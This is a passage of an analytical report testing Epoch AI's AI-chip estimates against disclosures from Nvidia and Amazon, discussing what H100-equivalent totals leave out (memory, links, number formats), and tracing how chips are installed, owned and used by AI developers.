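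Huang also put the revenue from the 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion, excluding networking, by multiplying Nvidia's computing revenue by Hopper's estimated share. At $25,000 per chip, that would mean 5 million Hoppers, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. At $30,000 per chip, it would mean 4.2 million, which is close to Huang's count but requires a higher price than his figures imply.

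Rounding may explain part of the gap, and so may server parts, although Huang's total should arguably include them. Epoch AI also counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade chip, as zero, which adds the L40's revenue to the H100's. But the L40 would have had to earn close to $20 billion to explain the gap, and one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. The remaining possibility is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to the older A100 or to Blackwell.

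This last explanation would also account for the missing Blackwells. If the whole $26 billion excess was really Blackwell revenue, the remaining $100 billion would give 4 million Hoppers at $25,000 per chip. The Blackwell estimate would rise to about 3.2 million, at the average price of roughly $39,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures. Both numbers would then be close to Huang's. However, Epoch AI considers Nvidia's commentary on the split between generations fairly specific, and $26 billion would be a large error, about a quarter of the Blackwell revenue in Epoch AI's figures.

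The estimated Blackwell price could also be wrong. Epoch AI's figures imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, which works out to about $33,000 each for 3 million chips. That is at the bottom of the range Epoch AI uses for the B200 and below its range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300. Cheaper versions such as the B100 may have made up a larger share of sales than Epoch AI assumed. In that case, Nvidia would have sold more chips than estimated, but they would have been less powerful on average.

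Rounding is unlikely to explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, not 6 million, and the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up. Nvidia also said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week. At that rate they would have installed about 936,000 chips in a quarter, while Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 651,000 Blackwells for the second quarter of 2025. The rate may not have held for the whole quarter, but it suggests that the table's figure is too low.

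The errors partly cancel when the two generations are combined. The estimate is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Huang's total of 7 million. In computing power, the estimate is about 7% too low, because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, and overcounts H100s and H200s.

### A check that was also an input

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because Epoch AI raised its prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's total. If it had divided its $126 billion by $24,000, the average price SemiAnalysis listed for both Hopper models in 2024, its estimate would have been more than 5 million chips.

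A programming error shows how much the match depends on the assumed chip prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its Nvidia code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the chip count. The Hopper estimate had matched Nvidia's disclosed number at launch with these unintended prices, and correcting them pushed it above that number. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the cumulative total almost back to where it had started.

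Adjusting a model to known totals is normal practice, and it probably improved the quarterly Hopper estimates. Epoch AI is also open about having done so. But because the disclosure helped to set the price, the model's agreement with it shows only that some plausible price reconciles Nvidia's revenue with its chip count. It is weak evidence of how accurate the model would have been without the adjustment.

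The Blackwell comparison is more informative, because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the 15% gap. It was still not a blind forecast, since Huang gave Nvidia's figure before the dataset appeared. A fair test would need Nvidia to disclose a new total after Epoch AI had published its estimate for the same period, as Amazon did.

### Amazon's Trainium2

When the dataset was launched in January 2026, Amazon had published no total for Trainium2. Amazon was building two campuses for Anthropic under a programme called Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the other near Canton, Mississippi. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, You and colleagues estimated that the Indiana campus had about 1 million Trainium2 chips and the Mississippi campus 300,000. They judged that these 1.3 million were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a range of 2 million to 3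 million and a central estimate of 2.5 million.

On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". On the earnings call it said "over 1.4 million", and "landed" could mean either delivered or already running. The figure also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI allows for an error of perhaps 10% from these ambiguities, which is far too little to explain an estimate that was 1.8 times too high.

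Two errors multiplied together. The first was in the count of chips at the two sites. Amazon had said that New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 chips by October and would have 1 million by the end of the year. Reasoning that Amazon must already have bought all the chips, even if some were not yet switched on, You and colleagues counted the full million. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle had about 714,000 chips in late December and the Mississippi site had 320,000, for a total of just over 1 million. The original count for the two sites was about 26% higher than this revised total.

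The second and larger mistake was in the sites' share of the total. If they held 1.03 million of 1.4 million chips, their share was 74%, not about half. This error alone would have made the estimate about 40% too high. The available evidence pointed to a larger share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown by 150% in a single quarter as the sites came online, from which You and colleagues inferred that the sites made up over half of the rental fleet. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic used far more Trainium chips than Amazon needed for its own services. However, Omdia had reported that Amazon deployed 1.3 million AI chips of all models in 2024, which made a large stock outside the two campuses seem plausible.

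You and colleagues also had a supply-chain estimate that proved much more accurate. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside for Amazon to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year, or 1.4 million if planned Trainium3 production went to Trainium2 instead. They judged that this forecast "now looks like an underestimate" and used it only to argue against a stock of 4 million or more. Epoch AI now estimates that about 300,000 Trainium2 chips were delivered in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, matching Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025.

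After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI rebuilt the site-based model with explicit ranges. It assumed that the two campuses held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. The result was 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The true figure is near the bottom of that interval, and the model produces it only if both shares are close to the top of their ranges, so even this version would have been a poor guide without the disclosure.

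The estimates are still not fully consistent. Epoch AI's revised timeline puts Trainium2 deliveries at about 750,000 chips by the middle of 2025, but its site estimates put that many at the two campuses alone. That would leave none for Amazon's other customers or for the capacity Anthropic already had elsewhere. Either the site estimates are still too high or Amazon received its chips earlier than in the timeline.

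Epoch AI corrected the dataset on 23 March, more than six weeks after the announcement. The correction removed about 1.1 million chips, or roughly 740,000 H100e, about 5% of the world total that Epoch AI had announced in January.

### Corrections without a disclosure

Google has not given Epoch AI a TPU total to check its estimates against, so the large revision of January 2026 was based on experts' comments. Epoch AI moved its estimate of v5e production earlier, with production ending by the end of 2024. It moved the estimated arrival of the first v6e chips back to the third quarter of 2024 but had them dominant by early 2025. The revision raised the estimated number of chips by 5% and their total computing power by 36%, making the average TPU in the dataset about 29% more powerful.

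This revision probably made the estimate more accurate, since the experts know more about TPU production than is public. Nobody outside Google and Broadcom can confirm that unless one of the companies releases a figure. The first estimate may have understated the TPUs' computing power by more than a quarter, or the second may overstate it.

Epoch AI double-counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips in the ownership dataset through a simple bookkeeping error. It calculates the chips of smaller Nvidia customers by subtracting those of large customers from the total, and it had not subtracted Oracle's properly. This kind of mistake is relatively easy to catch because the ownership total has to equal the sales total. A mistake in the sales data would carry into both datasets without creating a mismatch.

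Readers can also find smaller inconsistencies in the data. AMD's MI300A chip went largely into El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 44,500 of them. According to Epoch AI, most of these arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024, after which production declined. Epoch AI's January table lists about 54,000 MI300As for those two quarters, which leaves room for other buyers. But it lists 52,000 for the fourth quarter, the highest of any quarter, when the number should have been falling. These chips are far too few to affect the world total, but the fourth-quarter figure is hard to reconcile with the description of the method.

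### How much to trust the 90% intervals

If the 90% intervals are accurate, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. Nvidia's disclosures cover several years at once, while Epoch AI's January table gives an interval for each chip and quarter, so the intervals have to be combined before they can be compared with the disclosures. One way is to add up the low ends and the high ends separately, which assumes that the estimates are all off in the same direction and gives the widest reasonable range. The other is to treat the errors as independent, in which case they partly cancel and the range is narrower.

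| Chips | Estimate | Widest range | Range if errors are independent | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 million | 3.64–5.09 million | 4.08–4.57 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.17–2.97 million | 2.39–2.71 million | 3 million |

Huang's Blackwell total is just outside the widest range. His Hopper total is well inside the widest range but slightly outside the narrower one. If he rounded down from 4.1 million or 4.2 million, the true figure would be inside both. The widest range is probably closer to correct, because errors in price carry over from quarter to quarter.

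The January table gave no interval for Trainium2. Instead, Epoch AI attached a note to every entry: "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M in 2024-2025". The true number was 30% below 2 million. An interval of Epoch AI's usual width, about 1.5 times in either direction, would also have missed it, because the lower end would have been about 1.7 million.

Epoch AI was better at ranking its estimates by reliability. It said it was most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium, and the errors were smallest for Nvidia and largest for Trainium. It also said the large Trainium data centres gave a robust minimum for the total, and that minimum, 1.3 million, was slightly below the real figure. But it was too sure of how far the total must exceed that minimum.

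Three comparisons are too few to measure how accurate the intervals are in general, but they suggest that the intervals are too narrow. The only total that fell comfortably inside was the one Epoch AI had used to set its prices. Narrow intervals are also to be expected, because a Monte Carlo model covers only uncertainty in the inputs the modellers considered, within the ranges they chose. It does not cover a bug in the code, chips counted twice or a mistake about when Google changed its production line, all of which have happened since January 2026.

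An accurate estimate for one company also doesn't mean the others are accurate. The Google estimate requires several more assumptions than the Nvidia one, and for Huawei there is no company total to compare with the estimate.

### When different estimates share a source

Agreement between researchers' estimates is weaker evidence when they share sources, and in this field they often rely on the same few analysts. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for the prices of H100s and Blackwell racks, the growth of Trainium production, Anthropic's share of Trainium chips, the timing of TPU production and the number of Huawei's chips. It uses HSBC for Blackwell prices and Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue.

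If SemiAnalysis tends to estimate too high or too low, several of these estimates will be off in the same direction. Adding up the estimates for each designer and treating their errors as independent would then give too narrow an interval for the world total. The analysts may also rely on each other's estimates, or on the same remark by a company executive. Epoch AI notes that the outside analysts who cover Cambricon do not publish the models behind their estimates, so a reader cannot tell whether four similar numbers were reached independently.

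The Trainium2 case shows why a separate line of evidence is useful. Morgan Stanley based its forecast on TSMC's packaging capacity, without using satellite images or guesses about Anthropic's share. The forecast differed widely from the site-based estimate, and it was right. One success does not show that packaging data is more reliable in general, especially as the forecast also included about 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025, a number nobody has confirmed. But when two methods with different sources disagree by a factor of two, the uncertainty interval should include both estimates.

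### Amazon's figures since mid-2026

Amazon still publishes information about its chips, but in forms that are hard to compare with an estimate. Amazon (2026) reported in its results for the second quarter of 2026 that its chips business had passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion. That business includes Graviton, an ordinary server processor, as well as Trainium, and much of the Trainium income comes from renting chips out. Dividing the revenue by a purchase price would therefore not give the number of chips.

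On Amazon's next earnings call, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a figure closer to a count. He said the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to a Chinese-language report by 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips a year, or around 560,000 a quarter.

Jassy did not separate Amazon's own chips from those it buys from Nvidia. The 2.25 million chips would add about 1.5 million H100e a year if all were Trainium2s, and about 5.7 million if all were Nvidia B300s. His figure also counts installations, while Epoch AI tries to count deliveries. The figure could still be a rough check on how many chips the ownership dataset adds for Amazon each quarter, but it cannot show whether the Trainium estimate has improved since March.

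### What outsiders can check

Open publication made most of these errors visible, and anyone can change a price in Epoch AI's public code and rerun the calculation. Epoch AI also kept its original Trainium2 estimate in the description of its methods, next to Amazon's figure. For its newest dataset, on who uses the chips, Epoch AI publishes every intermediate quantity in its models, so a reader who disagrees with a result can find the step responsible.

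Readers cannot use the code to check the evidence behind the inputs, such as the experts' advice on the mix of TPUs. The changelog entry for the January revision does not name the experts or explain how they knew. Someone who doubts the 36% increase can repeat the arithmetic but cannot judge whether the v6e replaced the v5e when the experts said it did.

Outside checking also depends on how many people do it, and Epoch AI now supplies the figures on sales, ownership and use. Comparing its datasets can reveal slips such as the double counting of Oracle, but agreement between them is no evidence that their shared inputs are right. A second public count based on different sources would be more useful. Air Street Press could provide part of one, because it counts Nvidia GPUs by operator and separates those already deployed from those being installed or only announced. Separating planned chips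 from delivered ones would have reduced the first of the two Trainium2 errors, but not the second, larger one.

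## What does a total in H100-equivalents leave out?

Even with a perfect count of chips, a total in H100e would depend on a single line of each chip's specification, its peak rate of 8-bit operations. For an H100 that rate is about 1,980 trillion per second. Other chips compare with it as follows:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 620 trillion | 0.32 |
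| Nvidia B200 | 5,000 trillion | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,600 trillion | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,300 trillion | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,520 trillion | 0.77 |

The Ascend ratio comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses Epoch AI's method and counts 650,000 of these chips as 499,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses the ordinary "dense" rate for each chip. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high, but they apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate.

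Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful measure, because performing operations is what AI chips are for, but also "an imperfect proxy". Peak speed is also practical because it doesn't change when software improves, so a chip sold in 2022 counts as the same number of H100e in 2026. Researchers measure training runs in operations too, which makes it easy to work out what a stock of chips could train. At full speed, one million H100e would perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order, in about 14 hours. Real training runs reach only part of the peak rate, and at 40% of it the same run would take 35 hours.

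### The H20 and its memory

Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference (running a trained model).

A total in H100-equivalents (H100e) leaves out differences in memory. According to its published specifications, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. By memory speed, an H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s, eight times its value in H100e.

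Memory speed matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers learned in training, and a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. Producing one token for one user takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. An H100 can do this in 0.07 milliseconds, but it needs 21 milliseconds to read the 70 gigabytes of weights. Its processor is idle almost the whole time, so a faster one would hardly help.

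Operators therefore serve many users at once. The chip reads the weights once for the whole group but needs a separate cache for each user. The table below gives a simplified calculation of the tokens per second for this 70-billion-weight model, assuming that the chips fill their memory with users' caches and reach their full rated speeds.

| Setup | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
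| One chip, 1 GB of cache per user | 420 | 1,080 | 2.6 |
| Eight linked chips, 1 GB per user | 23,900 | 16,900 | 0.7 |
| Eight linked chips, 10 GB per user | 2,390 | 2,910 | 1.2 |

After loading the weights, a single H100 has room for 10 users and a single H20 for 26, which explains the large gap in the first row. Eight linked chips share one copy of the weights and have room for hundreds of users. With that many, the H20's slow processor becomes the bottleneck and the H100 performs better. Longer conversations need larger caches, so fewer users fit and memory becomes the bottleneck again.

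In all three cases, the H20 performs much better than 0.15 of an H100. It loses that advantage when processing a user's prompt, because a chip can process all the prompt's tokens together and its speed is then limited by arithmetic. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, an H100 would need about 0.7 seconds and an H20 about 4.7. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic, so 0.15 is a reasonable value for an H20 in a training cluster.

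The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, even though it has more and faster memory than the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on a 70-billion-weight model. Memory size can also determine whether a model fits. Wing calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Eight H200s can hold it, but eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so the operator must compress the model or split it across more machines.

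A total in H100e would treat two chips that AMD now sells, the MI450X and MI455X, as identical, even though they differ in memory capacity. According to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, AMD says that they have the same core computing capabilities and memory speed, but the MI450X has 288 gigabytes of memory and the MI455X has 432.

### Links, number formats and software

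A total in H100-equivalents (H100e) leaves out the speed of the links between chips. Large models run on many chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, to comply with the 2022 export rules. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese customers bought as 116,000 H100e. That is accurate for a small model on one chip, but a cluster of H800s training a large model would spend more time waiting for data than a cluster of H100s.

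The number format can matter even more. Nvidia's GB300, a B300 sold in a rack of 72 chips, performs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, but Amazon's Trainium3 has no such speed-up. Trainium3 is about half as fast as the GB300 at 8 bits and only about 17% as fast at 4 bits, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026). Which ratio applies depends on whether the model still works well at 4-bit precision.

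Neither ratio predicts which chip is cheaper for generating text. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 has about 60% of the GB300's memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) at about 30% of the total cost of ownership. A dollar spent on Trainium3 therefore buys twice as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on the GB300, but little more than half as much 4-bit arithmetic. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) replayed real coding sessions and found that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other chip tested except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments. The result also reflects Amazon's low costs, so it doesn't mean that one Trainium3 can do the work of one GB300.

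Software can change the performance of installed chips without changing their value in H100e. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the November 2026 round of an industry benchmark for training speed, AMD's results improved by about 20% on the same hardware, and Nvidia's by 20–85% depending on the model. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well Huawei's Ascend chips and their software perform, so 499,000 H100e of Ascends may deliver less computing performance than the same total in Nvidia chips.

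### Other ways to add chips together

US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the width of the numbers it processes:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

An H100's TPP at 8 bits is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast and the numbers are twice as wide, so the result is the same. Most chips follow this pattern, which is why Epoch AI says the choice between TPP and H100e usually doesn't matter. Google's older TPU v4 is an exception because it runs equally fast at 8 and 16 bits. It counts as 0.14 of an H100 in H100e and 0.28 in TPP.

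The main threshold in the US export rules of October 2023 is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just below the A100's 5,000. The H20 scores about 2,400, which is 15% of the H100's score and the same ratio as in H100-equivalents. TPP doesn't include memory either, so it undervalues the H20 for inference just as much as H100-equivalents do.

Another option is to count memory instead of arithmetic. The table below gives each chip's value relative to an H100 by three different specifications:

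| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Trainium3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Counting chips by memory would rank the H20 above the H100 for everything, including training, where the H20 is worse. Averaging the columns would give a less extreme result, but it would require choosing a weight for each one, and the right weights depend on the work the chips are doing.

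### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which compares chips on a fixed workload. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on a long task such as programming. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. Support for low-precision numbers also affects the score.

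Long contexts like this are now common. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that long agent sessions dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports that coding agents routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens.

In the IPI model, one GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. No single specification accounts for this, since the GB300's 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H200's, its memory is twice as large and its memory bandwidth is 1.7 times as high. Much of the advantage probably comes from combining large memory with fast links and 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, a model with a trillion weights fills 1,000 of the 1,128 gigabytes in a server with eight H200s, leaving 16 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. At 4 bits, the same model fills 500 of the roughly 20,700 gigabytes in a GB300 rack, leaving about 280 per chip.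 Each GB300 then has room for about 17 times as much cache as an H200, although its memory bandwidth limits how many users it can serve at an acceptable speed.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, gain the most under the index. By mid-2026 they supplied 50% of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its agentic inference capacity. Per H100e, Blackwell chips average 2.7 times the inference capacity of all other chips. The TPU v7 supplied another 14% of inference capacity, and all remaining chips, including the H100, H200, Trainium and Ascend, supplied only 13%. The H20 should gain on the H100 under this index, but it should fall further behind the GB300 because it comes in smaller linked groups and has no fast 4-bit arithmetic.

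The index also changes the estimate of growth. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The gap should narrow, since the next step in the IPI model, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, is about 2.2-fold.

That interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, not about whether the model is right. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300's actual output was about half the calculated figure. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. But if only Blackwells do, inference capacity grew less than 4.6-fold, possibly as little as 2.9-fold, which would still be slightly more than the growth in 8-bit computing power. The index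 also doesn't account for how mature each chip's software is, so it probably overstates the capacity of chips with less developed software than Nvidia's.

### When the choice of measure changes the answer

H100e works well for questions about training, such as how many operations a company could use to train its next model. It also works for comparing companies that own a similar mix of chips, because every measure gives nearly the same ranking. If two cloud companies own mainly GB300s, the one with twice as many has about twice the capacity, whether measured in H100e, TPP, memory or IPI.

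The measure matters much more for estimating how many people or agents the world's chips can serve. A company that replaced 100,000 H200s with the same number of GB300s would have 2.5 times as many H100e, but eight times the agentic inference capacity under the IPI model. Comparisons between owners of different chips also depend on the measure. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. All the chips in that test handled single requests and used 8-bit numbers, so the Nvidia chips didn't benefit from their fast 4-bit arithmetic.

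China's share of the world's computing power also depends on the measure. ChinaTalk puts the capacity available to China, including chips it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. Counting every H20 as one H100 would raise China's total to about 4.1 million and its share to 19%. Recounting all chips by inference capacity could still lower the share, because Blackwell chips would also count for more, and companies outside China own most of them.

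## Where do the chips go after they are sold, and who uses them?

The world total of 20 million H100e counts chips sold by the end of 2025. Chips must be built into servers, installed and connected to power before they can run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

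### From sale to operation

| Stage | Known duration | Counted as sold? |
|---|---|---|
| In the designer's inventory | Not public | No |
| At a server maker | Not public | Yes |
| In storage or being installed | About three months at one cloud company in early 2025 | Yes |
| Running | About three to six years | Yes |
| Retired | – | Yes |

The sales and ownership totals do not include chips still in inventory. Nvidia's inventory was worth about $21 billion at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of its recent quarterly sales. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD report inventory in dollars rather than chips, so outsiders have to guess how much of it is AI chips. At the estimated production cost of $6,400 per chip, $1 billion of finished B200s would be about 156,000 chips.

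Nvidia often sells to server makers such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, and books the revenue before those companies have built the chips into servers. About 20% of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. Epoch AI does not adjust its ownership figures for the time chips spend with server makers, so it may credit a cloud company with chips the company has not yet received.

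Evidence about how quickly chips are installed comes mainly from CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", which are newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. In May 2025 CoreWeave said its hardware took about three months from delivery to earning money. By the end of the year it was installing more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks. But it counted those weeks from the day it got access to the data centre, so the figure leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for the building.

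New hardware can take longer to install. In early 2025, many of Nvidia's first Blackwell racks overheated, which reportedly delayed installation for months after cloud companies received them. Epoch AI uses a range of one and a half to six months for installation delays, but says it lacks detailed evidence.

A three-month delay matters this much only because sales are growing so fast. The world's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and about a fifth of everything ever sold was sold in that year's last quarter. If the stock had grown by 30% a year instead, the same delay would have lowered the running total by about 6%.

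Using the same delay for every chip can also give the wrong estimate of how much computing capacity is running. Suppose that two-thirds of all chips wait a year and the rest start work immediately. If the stock grew from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e over the year, about 11 million would be running at the end. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

Amazon's figure for Trainium2 may count chips that were already installed. If so, adjusting the whole total for installation delays removes too much, but the effect is small because Trainium2 chips make up only about 5% of that total.

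### Chips waiting for power

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 79,000 chips waiting for power at the end of 2025. This figure comes from a model based on the capacity CoreWeave planned to add in early 2026, and it looks too high. Epoch AI's estimates of CoreWeave's total chips (520,000) and chips in operation (497,000) differ by only 23,000. The 79,000 figure matches the number of chips CoreWeave would have installed in the whole first quarter of 2026, but the model assumes CoreWeave had bought only about 40% of those, or roughly 32,000, in advance.

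On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press counted 100,128 Blackwells in Nvidia's rack systems as deployed and 308,640 as "installing". The "installing" figure includes about 110,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis, although Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 chips there had been running since October 2025. It can also include chips that are still on order, so it is not a count of chips in storage.

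Neither source shows a large, lasting stockpile. Buyers have a strong reason to avoid one, because a chip that costs more than $30,000 brings in no revenue while it is in storage. They may still buy early to secure scarce supply, but if power shortages kept chips idle for long, buyers would eventually order fewer. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that most chips bought earlier have been put to use, though this inference is weak for chips bought in the latest quarter or two.

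### Retired chips

Retired chips reduce the total much less than installation delays do. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so some sold in 2022 may already be out of use. It estimates that the world added 2.7 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, chips sold before 2024 account for only about 1.8 million of that. Even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total would fall by less than a tenth.

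Demand has also kept older chips in service. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, many of them low-powered models. Epoch AI assumes that the company retired about half of them in 2023, but it assumes no retirements for 2026 because customers still want older GPUs. Retirements would affect a plain count of chips more than a total in H100 equivalents, since the oldest chips are also the slowest.

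### Who owns the chips?

Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google through the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers is harder.

Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about 50%, but it does not name them, and the group it reports on varies. Its "large cloud service providers" seem to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, while its "hyperscalers" also include Meta. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide the revenue further. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was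 about 21%.

Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending. If Meta had bought a constant 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The largest customers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is higher than their share of the revenue. If they account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then

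chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get about 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average.

According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They own about 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips, but their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also own all the chips they designed. Epoch AI earlier estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds. Most of the difference probably comes from correcting the double-counting of Oracle's chips. Removing a million H100e of other companies' chips from a total of 21 million raises a share of 67% to about 70%.

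Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. TPUs provide around 3.7 million of these, and Nvidia chips provide the rest. Meta has about 2.3 million H100e. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

Most of the remaining chips probably belong to neoclouds. CoreWeave has about 850,000 H100e, and there are dozens of smaller neoclouds. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100e for training. No estimate exists for many other owners.

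Assigning all TPUs to Google will not work for 2026. Broadcom said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of them, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 gigawatt of TPU capacity that year, which Epoch AI calculates would be about 600,000 TPUv7s. Some sites also have several legal owners. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, for example, but Epoch AI assigns all the site's chips to xAI because it tracks which company controls them.

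### Who uses them?

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimated how much capacity they and three other developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
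| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing the mix of chips. One megawatt can run about 690 H100s, including their servers and other computing equipment, or about 480 GB200s, which count as 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would equal 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added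 each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

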